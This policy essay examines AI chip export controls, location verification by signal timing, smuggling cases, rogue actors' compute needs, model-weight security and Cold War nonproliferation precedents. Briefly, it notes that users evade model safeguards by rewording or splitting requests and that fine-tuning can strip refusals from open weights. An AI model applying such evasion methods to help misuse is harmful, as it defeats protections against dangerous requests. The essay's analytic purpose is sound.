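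Firms with a good record might be exempt from licensing if they reported every resale or move to officials. Officials could then follow a chip through several owners, and if it turned up with somebody else, they would know that an owner had hidden a sale. But smugglers don't report their sales, so officials wouldn't discover a hidden sale until somebody looked for the chip. The exemption also makes trusted firms attractive to smugglers, who could buy one or bribe its staff. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

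Inspectors also have to check the records against the chips themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China. Inspectors visiting the facility would find fewer chips than it had declared. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those used in nuclear verification could show whether the servers had moved, and satellites could spot large undeclared data centres. Offenders would risk fines, criminal charges or a ban on buying more chips.

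An owner could fool inspectors by borrowing chips for the day or filling the racks with dummies, and a camera shows only the outside of a server. Inspectors also can't test every chip. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips and inspectors check 300 at random. They have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 100 are gone, but only about a 39% chance if 16 are gone. Those 16 chips would fit in two servers in an ordinary room, where satellite images would not reveal them.

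### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Location checks time a chip's reply to a server at a known site, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip. Because signals take time to travel, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

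Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the route adds delay.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore, where a company says it keeps its chips. A chip there might reply in 1 millisecond, which puts it within 100 km of the landmark. If a smuggler has moved it to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, the reply takes at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. The smuggler can make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but can't make it look nearer. A chip in Singapore on a congested network might also take 26 milliseconds, so a slow reply gives inspectors a reason to check but doesn't prove that anyone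 has moved the chip.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Singapore is a hard case because a 100 km circle around it includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies only to fibre. Radio and laser links can approach 300, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

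The test fails if someone steals the key. A smuggler who copied a chip's key to a cheap computer in Singapore could have that computer sign every random number and reply within 1 millisecond while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The landmark would then be measuring its distance to the key instead of the chip. Without the key, the computer in Singapore would have to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would add back the 26 milliseconds. The hardware must therefore protect the key, and each chip needs its own so that one theft doesn't compromise the rest.

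A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet. Its missed checks would alert the regulator without showing where it had gone.

CSET compared ways of locating chips on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It favours a central system that locates chips by timing signals, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It found this more robust than video inspections or inventory software, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. But it expects the system only to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and says its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

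The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes location checks outright, arguing that they would be unreliable at scale and would create new security weaknesses. It compares them to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The comparison is a little unfair for a simple location check, which needn't give anyone access to a customer's data, but it fits better when the same mechanism can turn the chip off.

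### Permits, limits on linking and disposal

Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that can turn themselves off. Each chip would regularly need a new digital permit signed by its provider. Before renewing the permit, a trusted authority could require the chip to pass a location check and provide cryptographic proof that nobody had tampered with it. Without a valid permit, the chip would stop working, much like a stolen iPhone that its owner has disabled. If permits lasted 30 days, a smuggler could use a stolen chip for at most 30 days.

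Such permits add a second key to protect, the provider's signing key. A thief who stole it could issue permits for any number of chips, which would be far worse than the theft of a single chip's key. An attacker might also find a flaw that lets the chip skip the check, or might turn back the clock the chip uses to tell when a permit expires. Honest customers also have reason to worry, because a foreign company or government could disable hardware they had paid for.

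The paper also proposes letting each chip exchange data only with an approved list of other chips, and blocking some kinds of work, such as training, unless permission is given. The list is aimed at large clusters, because training a leading model requires many thousands of chips to share results constantly. Anyone who wanted to expand a cluster would have to ask, so the authorities would know they wanted more computing power. But a group that needed only eight linked chips might never reach the limit, and engineers might evade it by linking small clusters through ordinary networks, though training would then be slower. Blocking training is also difficult, because training a model and running one use much the same arithmetic.

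When an owner declares a chip broken or obsolete, officials would verify its disposal. Otherwise the owner could report working chips as scrap and sell them. An owner might still cheat by handing over a broken chip under a working one's serial number, since a chip that no longer runs can't produce a cryptographic signature to prove its identity.

This last step may matter more for rogue actors than for great powers. Belfield's point that chips soon go out of date applies to a company competing to build the best model, but a terrorist cell could use an old chip that can still run a dangerous model.

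Manufacturers could add many of these features to existing chips by updating their firmware, the code closest to the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues hope this would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers obtain, though they don't expect perfect security. They also hope protection will improve as owners replace old hardware.

### What exists in December 2026

American law is moving towards compulsory chip tracking. The original Senate text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. A committee later voted 42–0 for an amended House version, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

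The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored it, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. By then the draft allowed tracking through inspections, company attestations or location signals. Attestations would be by far the weakest of the three, since a dishonest company could sign a false one.

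On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill with new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three export control bills in the package and describes Congress as on track to pass them within days. As of 9 December the package was not yet law.

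According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department has required licences since 19 November for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also covers chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from using remote access to avoid restrictions on physical shipments.

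Nvidia has built some of the tracking itself, announcing opt-in fleet-monitoring software in December 2025. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects data from customers' servers and times their communication with Nvidia's servers, according to a TechInformed article based on a Reuters report. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for emerging cloud providers outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips.

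That is a small share of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia has sold. The software can cryptographically confirm the identity and configuration of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can only monitor the older Hopper chips. Nvidia also says the software is not a "kill switch", according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. A smuggler who removed the software would end Nvidia's monitoring and still have a working chip. Nvidia would have to treat the loss of contact as a warning and send someone to investigate.

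Smuggling has continued on a large scale. Parameter, a markets news site, reports that American investigators found networks that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped divert them to China, which the company denies. A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would be over 230,000 chips at the same price, though it is unclear from the headline how many of the sales were illegal. CSET says that chips are indisputably reaching unauthorised countries, but that the exact volume is unknown.

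These cases all concern China. They show that a well-funded buyer can get thousands of chips past existing controls, but they don't show that terrorists or small pariah states have tried.

### How much computing power a rogue actor needs

A rogue actor could train a frontier model (one of the most capable in the world), fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a small set of examples, or use an existing model as it is. These options differ so much in cost that a control on one may have no effect on another.

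By a standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and generating text takes about two. Assume a model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token, and chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second and rent for $3 an hour. Training the model on 100 trillion tokens then takes 6 × 300 billion × 100 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁶, operations.

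| Illustrative task | Tokens | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 100 trillion | 125 million | $375 million |
| Fine-tune it | 100 million | 125 | $375 |
| Generate text with it | 100 million | About 42 | About $125 |

Training would take 100,000 chips 52 days, while fine-tuning would take 16 chips about eight hours. The figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, and small jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than large ones. But even at a hundred times the cost shown in the table, fine-tuning would cost only $37,500.

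Someone who uses a model through its developer's service needs no AI chips of their own. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan writes that several hundred dollars buys access to models that can reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and outperform nearly all human programmers.

Chip controls could therefore stop a rogue actor from training its own frontier model, though terrorist groups are unlikely to try when existing models are so much cheaper. Controls could also limit how many copies of a model a group can run. This matters more for a large hacking campaign, which could use many agents at once, than for someone seeking help with a pathogen, who might need only a few long conversations. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of hacking agents searching for weaknesses in parallel.

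Even that takes few chips. If 1,000 agents each generated a million tokens a day, the model in the table would need about 17 chips running continuously, or 170 if they were ten times less efficient. At $30,000 each, 170 chips would cost about $5 million. That might be too much for a small cell, but a successful criminal gang could afford it.

### Downloading, renting and stealing

Open-weight models are the easiest way around chip denial. Anyone can download the trained parameters, and the developer can't recall them. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. One or two servers with eight modern chips each can run it. Chip controls can make those servers harder to get, but they can't change the information the model contains.

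The developer can change that before release. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 open-weight model.

Removing data before training is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Someone with the weights can fine-tune away a refusal and recover the ability, but if the model never learned something, they have to find the material and teach it. However, much of what makes a model good at hacking probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making a worse product. Removing data may work better for biology, where more of the danger lies in specialised knowledge.

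Rogue actors could also get around the controls by renting chips. A chip in a commercial data centre stays where its licence says it should be, so inspectors and location checks find nothing wrong even if a terrorist is using it from another continent. The November rule on remote access helps against companies based in embargoed countries, but it wasn't written for a small group that rents 16 chips overnight under a false name, which could hardly count as "significant" computing power. The cloud provider would have to find out who its customer really was, and Hendrycks and colleagues list checking customers' identities among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

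A rogue actor could also steal model weights that a developer chose not to publish. Copying a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at a billion bits per second. A stolen model might be more dangerous than an open-weight one of equal ability, because a company that expects to run a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and rely on monitoring its users to prevent misuse.

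### Protecting models as well as chips

Hendrycks and colleagues expected some of these gaps, so their plan adds two more layers, information security and AI security. For information security, developers would fix known flaws in their computer systems and guard against employees who might leak or sell a model. They cite the vetting and continuous monitoring of people who work with dangerous weapons information. They also acknowledge that strict security slows research, which gives competing companies a reason to neglect it.

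One simple precaution is to limit the outgoing connection from the servers that hold a company's model weights. At a million bits per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months instead of two hours, giving staff far more time to notice. An employee could still carry out the weights on a hard drive, so companies would also need physical security and vetting.

AI security means training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it, much as companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for known pathogens. Users can sometimes get round the safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. They can also switch to a less careful developer, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Chan recommends that American and Chinese developers follow common guidelines.

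These safeguards work best while the developer runs the model, because the developer can then watch for misuse and close accounts. Information security keeps others from copying the model. If someone does get a copy, chip controls limit what they can do with it, though only weakly for a small group. The layers therefore make up for some of one another's failures, but neither information security nor monitoring can help if a developer deliberately publishes a dangerous model. The plan needs developers to withhold such models or remove enough dangerous knowledge first, and tracking chips doesn't enable a government to make them do so.

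Physical controls could still help after a rogue actor has obtained a capable AI model. A would-be bioterrorist would also need materials and practical skill, and governments can try to restrict the materials. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis equipment. He also warns that work in laboratories and on computers doesn't require the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. Physical controls may help less against hackers, who may need only the model, a computer and a target.

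### Pariah states and small groups

Chip denial would be most useful against pariah states. A government like North Korea's might want its own models for its armed forces and surveillance, or to avoid depending on foreign software. It would need thousands of chips and would have to keep replacing them, so licensing officials and inspectors would have many chances to catch it. The training run in the table would take almost three years on the roughly 5,000 chips in the $160 million smuggling case, and by then the model would be far behind the frontier.

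Such a state could still use 5,000 chips to train a smaller model in about ten days. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, needs a hundredth of the computing power. The chips could also run thousands of copies of an open-weight or stolen model. Pariah states have intelligence services, front companies, and long experience evading sanctions to help them get the chips. Denial would probably hold back their most ambitious AI projects but not prevent them from having capable AI.

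A small group can often do without its own chips, and any it does need are too few for inspectors to find reliably. Against such groups, chip controls matter much less than safeguards on models, the security of model weights, and the decisions of companies that publish open-weight models.

Chip denial works best against pariah states, which are also the rogue actors that threats are most likely to restrain. It does least to stop terrorist cells, which are harder to deter because they have much less to lose.

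## How did Washington and Moscow deny others the bomb while threatening each other?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can deny dangerous technology to others. They write that "bitter adversaries" agreed on guarding dangerous materials because self-preservation required it. The two superpowers did cooperate on this from the early 1960s, but they directed nearly all of the work at governments, often friendly ones, and did little about terrorists until the Cold War ended.

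### The treaty's bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It allows nuclear weapons only to members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire such weapons, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

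In return, these countries got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise about disarmament. They had wanted a commitment to disarm, but as Gibbons (2021) recounts, they got a "watered down" clause in which all members agreed to pursue negotiations in good faith.

Countries that gave up the bomb also gained some assurance about their neighbours. Each would be worse off if the country next door built one, so it had to believe that somebody would stop any cheating. Only the superpowers could make that believable. France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992, but Washington and Moscow had influence over most of the other countries able to build a bomb.

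Moscow's main concern was West Germany. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which Soviet leaders saw as a step towards a German bomb. Washington dropped the plan, and the two governments agreed on a clause under which nuclear powers promise not to hand over nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone. American weapons could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them.

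A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG [West Germany]." He thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a third world war. The historian Leopoldo Nuti quotes him in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of scholars' reviews of recent work on nonproliferation.

### Hostility and cooperation side by side

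| Years | Hostility | Cooperation against proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–63 | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 |
| 1968 | Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, 20–21 August | Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature, 1 July |
| 1975–77 | The superpowers back opposing sides in Angola | Nuclear suppliers meet in London and agree on export guidelines |
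| 1977 | Soviet media accuse Washington of helping South Africa build a bomb | Moscow warns Washington about a South African test site |
| 1979–80 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | A convention on protecting nuclear material opens for signature, March 1980 |
| 1982–85 | Soviet forces shoot down a Korean airliner, September 1983; Soviet negotiators leave missile talks, November 1983 | Consultations on nonproliferation about twice a year; joint work at the treaty's 1985 review conference |

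Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. President Johnson called off the announcement of a summit with Soviet leaders, and the Senate put off its vote on the treaty until March 1969. The treaty came into force a year later, on 5 March 1970. The invasion delayed the treaty, but both governments still wanted it, since Moscow had as much reason as before to worry about a German bomb.

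Agreements limiting the superpowers' own arsenals were more fragile than agreements to keep weapons from third parties, which required neither superpower to trust the other with its survival. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to set aside SALT II, a treaty capping both sides' long-range nuclear forces, and it never came into force.

The talks that produced what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, describes how the Americans approached the talks. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pressed for stricter export rules, and his staff suggested bringing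 in the Soviets first. His deputy observed that Moscow was at least as strict as Washington in every area of nuclear exports.

### The South African test site

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that his government had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa and little leverage over it, so it needed Western governments to act.

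The Americans were sceptical at first. On 10 August the acting secretary of state, Warren Christopher, drafted a reply for Carter saying that the United States had no evidence of a South African weapon or of preparations for a test (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). In it he asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, and accepted that the two powers had a "special responsibility" to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

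Four days later, the Americans had found the site. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), a message to the French foreign minister, confirmed that a facility in the Kalahari Desert had many essential features of an underground test site. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then put pressure on South Africa.

On 22 August Christopher called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him South Africa had promised that it had no nuclear explosives, did not intend to develop any and would not test one. Dobrynin called this a first step in the right direction, as Christopher reported in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow. Carter also publicly asked South Africa to open its nuclear programme to international inspection, according to a telegram home from the South African Embassy in the US (1977).

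Soviet propaganda continued despite the cooperation. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to Tokyo, records that after Moscow's private approach, the Soviet news agency TASS accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to build the bomb. Christopher's draft already included a complaint about a press statement in Moscow. Yet White House officials later told the *New York Times* that they were impressed that Brezhnev had raised the matter privately and that the episode had eased relations, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a news agency report from that month. Both accounts may be honest, but the secret papers show more irritation than the officials admitted to the newspaper.

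Potter and Bidgood count the episode as a success because South Africa halted its preparations for a test. They stress that Moscow's warning might have exposed a spy in the South African navy, who was probably its source, and that Washington strained its relations with Pretoria. *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) describes an administration already at odds with South Africa over apartheid, which makes the American sacrifice look smaller. American diplomats also wanted a quick answer because an anti-apartheid conference was about to open in Lagos, and they expected demands for extreme measures if South Africa gave no public assurance.

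South Africa's promise was false. The two superpowers had stopped it from testing a bomb, but it went on to build six. Carter had aimed mainly to prevent a test. According to Pierce, he was willing to let the South Africans lie about their plans to save face, and his national security adviser rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask." The Americans knew about the enrichment plant that produced the bombs' uranium, but it stayed closed to inspectors.

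### Why the superpowers cooperated

Scholars disagree about why Washington and Moscow cooperated. The disagreement matters for AI because some of the possible causes could recur between the United States and China, while others were specific to the 1960s.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) use a game-theoretic model to combine two older explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first is that it was a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb because they preferred a world where few had it. The second is that it was a cartel, which the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In the model, the treaty needs both willing members and coercion. Some states will want the bomb whatever the rest do, so the superpowers must coerce them, but coercion takes so many resources that they can do this only if there are few such states.

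They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers often reached their understandings in private, sometimes disguised them, and made other states bear the burden. Working together let the superpowers share enforcement. It also protected each from the risk of losing a client to the other side by punishing it for seeking the bomb.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers didn't push for the treaty in the 1950s because each then expected to gain from helping selected allies. The Soviet Union gave China nuclear assistance, and the United States planned to share weapons within NATO. Then France began to defy Washington and China broke with Moscow, and both superpowers learned that an ally with its own bomb is harder to control.

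Nuti doubts this. He argues in the Maddux forum that Germany, not China, was Moscow's chief worry all along, and that the decisive change was in the nuclear balance. While the United States was safe from Soviet attack, it could share nuclear weapons with allies at little risk. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war started by an ally could destroy the United States. Washington therefore wanted fewer countries to control nuclear weapons, and nonproliferation was partly a result of its new relationship with Moscow rather than its cause.

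Nuti's account is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine deterrence with denial, because in it deterrence leads to denial. Two powers that can ruin each other have good reason to stop third parties from dragging them into a war. Coe and Vaynman's account is less encouraging, because in it the superpowers agreed to prevent proliferation only after suffering from it. Rivals who wait until AI proliferation has harmed them might not get the chance to act. Both explanations are probably partly true. Moscow's concern about Germany overlapped with its quarrel with China, and it is hard to tell from the surviving papers how much each mattered.

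Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also argues that the superpowers pursued arms control both to avoid accidental nuclear war and to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Moscow feared that such challenges could upset the balance between them and lead to conflict. The countries being constrained complained of "superpower collusion" at the time.

The historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was an aim of American policy in its own right, separate from containing communism. Washington pursued it with treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats of force, against friends as well as enemies. It wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep its freedom of action, which even a weak country can limit if it has the bomb. Working with Moscow was one method among many. Bell (2023) lists it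 alongside American pressure on West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes.

*To Stem the Tide* (Gavin, 2015) notes that the United States even asked the Soviet Union to join it in military strikes on China's nuclear programme. Moscow did not take up the idea, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues mention American thinking about crippling that programme as a precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project. The request to Moscow was also an attempt at joint denial, and it failed even though the Soviet Union had by then fallen out with China. Moscow was willing to help write rules against new nuclear powers but not to enforce them by going to war alongside its main enemy.

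The political scientist Joseph Nye, who worked on nonproliferation in Carter's State Department, put more weight on learning. In his 1987 article *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes*, he argued that the two governments had gradually gained some shared knowledge about nuclear dangers, which changed how each understood its own interests. They had not settled their overall rivalry, but they cooperated in areas where they had learned similar lessons. Nonproliferation was one of the strongest areas of cooperation.

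Officials still had to act on their countries' shared interests, and *Once and Future Partners* (Potter and Bidgood, 2018) examines how they did so. Its case studies include two negotiations over matters that now seem obscure. One was about nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals and putting out gas-well fires. The Soviet Union carried out 122 of these, and because nobody could tell them from weapons tests, the two sides negotiated rules for them from 1963 to 1976. The other negotiation produced a joint draft treaty against radiological weapons. The treaty never came into force, but the work on it kept officials from both countries in regular contact for years.

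Potter and Bidgood identify several conditions for cooperation in these cases. Senior leaders supported the work, and both governments had institutions that argued for it, such as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The officials also knew one another well. Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet Union and George Bunn of the United States settled a dispute over the scope of IAEA inspections while hiking near Geneva. Personal trust helped officials find terms their governments could accept. It is less clear that trust could have created agreement where interests conflicted, and Potter and Bidgood chose to study cases in which the two sides tried to work together.

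Both superpowers also made exceptions when other goals were more urgent. Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Carter's defence secretary said that American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme would be "set aside for the time being" in practice, though not officially. Moscow declined to criticise India's 1974 nuclear test.

### Denying technology to the Soviet Union itself

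Throughout these years the United States and its allies ran another system of export controls, against the Soviet bloc. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in January 1950. By the late 1980s it included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and each enforced them through its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed the consent of all the others.

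Advanced computers were on the industrial list, which makes CoCom a precursor to today's chip controls. Companies also evaded its controls. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union large machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian state company supplied the computer controls. The sale came to light only in 1987.

The United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union began the nuclear suppliers' talks in London in 1975. All but the Soviet Union also belonged to CoCom. These six countries worked with Soviet officials in London to decide which nuclear goods to keep from other countries, and met in Paris through CoCom to decide which goods, including some nuclear ones, to keep from the Soviet Union.

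The Soviet Union could resent the CoCom embargo and still support controls on nuclear exports. It had its own reactors, enrichment plants and bombs, so it joined the London talks as a supplier with something to withhold, and the embargo could not change that. It wanted strict controls for its own security, and nobody asked Soviet officials to help enforce the embargo against their own country.

This case is the best historical evidence that a power can deny technology to its rival and still work with that rival to deny technology to others. But the two efforts used separate instruments, with separate lists and meetings, whereas American chip controls combine both aims in one set of rules.

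CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with Russia as a member.

### From pariah governments to terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty united powers "to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands." This misdescribes the treaty, whose drafters were worried about governments. IAEA inspectors check whether a government has diverted material from its own civilian programme, not whether the material is protected from theft. The treaty does hinder terrorists as a side effect, because its ban on giving nuclear weapons to any recipient covers them, and a country with fewer nuclear sites has less for them to steal.

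The superpowers began working to prevent the theft of nuclear material during the Cold War, though most of the serious work came later. In their guidelines of the 1970s, the suppliers asked buyers to protect nuclear material physically, and the 1980 convention, which both superpowers joined, set standards for guarding it during international transport.

In December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress set aside up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme, named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, paid to scrap missiles and bombers, improve security at storage sites, and help move warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to Russia. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, where it had been stored in a poorly guarded factory.

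Hendrycks and colleagues use the Nunn–Lugar programme to argue that Washington could encourage China to safeguard its AI chips. The programme supports their claim that one state can benefit when another guards its dangerous goods. But it wasn't a bargain between hostile equals, because Russia in the 1990s was short of money and had largely stopped threatening the United States. It let American contractors into some of its most sensitive sites in return for help it needed. China has no such need, and a country that expects sabotage would be reluctant to show foreigners where its chips are.

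Rules aimed directly at non-state groups followed in the 2000s. Investigators had exposed Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials involved. In July 2006 Presidents Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which their countries co-chaired. Nearly 90 countries eventually joined its exercises and training, but it placed no binding duties on them.

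These are the closest precedents for keeping dangerous technology from terrorists, and all date from a time when Washington and Moscow were on tolerable terms. The Cold War shows that enemies can jointly deny weapons to states, but it barely tested whether they can do the same with terrorists.

Biological weapons are a worse precedent than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons for everyone, then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in the world. The convention did not provide for inspections, and Russia's president admitted the programme only in 1992. Moscow complied far better with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably because that treaty let it keep its bombs. The AI proposal resembles the nuclear treaty in that neither power would have to give up the chips it denies to others.

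### What happened after 2014 and 2022

Cooperation had begun to shrink before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia declined to renew the main Nunn–Lugar agreement, which expired in 2013, and a narrower one replaced it. At the end of 2014, Russian officials told the United States that Russia would no longer accept most of the remaining help with security at nuclear sites. Russia skipped the last Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in 2016, and later that year suspended an agreement under which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium.

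Russia and the United States continued some joint work. Both joined the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia shipped about 11 tonnes of Iran's low-enriched uranium out of the country that December. *End of an Era* (Potter and Bidgood, 2021) includes a chapter by Noah Mayhew on why cooperation to reduce the use of highly enriched uranium had lasted.

But at a 2018 meeting of the treaty's members, Potter and Bidgood watched the American and Russian delegations trade accusations over chemical attacks, missile treaties and even Hiroshima. They concluded that nonproliferation had once been largely immune to such quarrels but no longer was.

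Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did much more damage. The United States paused the work of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. That August, Russia blocked the final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference because of its passages on the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops had occupied. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, called the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China "dim", though it advised officials to be ready for any opening. The Security Council did extend the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 for another ten years in November 2022, but this required little of its members.

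Cooperation survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan but suffered badly over Ukraine, perhaps partly because the habits and institutions behind it had already weakened. Washington abolished its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999, and the generation of Timerbaev and Bunn had retired. Commercial competition has also grown. Gibbons finds little evidence that Russia and China press their reactor customers to accept the strictest inspections, citing Egypt, which obtained nuclear assistance while refusing them. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, blames great-power rivalry more generally. She warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China, but argues that cooperation would still serve all three.

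North Korea's case suggests a simpler explanation, that Russia gave up policing North Korea once North Korea had something to sell. Russia voted for every major round of UN nuclear sanctions on the country between 2006 and 2017. Then the war in Ukraine left Russia short of ammunition, which North Korea could supply. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions, and the panel closed at the end of April.

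## Can chip controls target rogue actors while Washington also restricts China?

The United States uses AI chip controls against China as well as rogue actors, and it treats China mainly as a buyer to refuse. Under joint denial, it would be asking China to help enforce rules that exist largely to hold China back.

Hendrycks distinguishes between keeping chips from terrorists and keeping them from powerful states. He thinks every major power can support keeping chips from terrorists, and that each benefits if the others know where their own chips are, just as the United States benefits if Russia keeps track of its uranium. A major power gains nothing from being denied chips itself. Hendrycks thinks denying chips to major powers is worth considering, but he doesn't base the case for cooperation on it.

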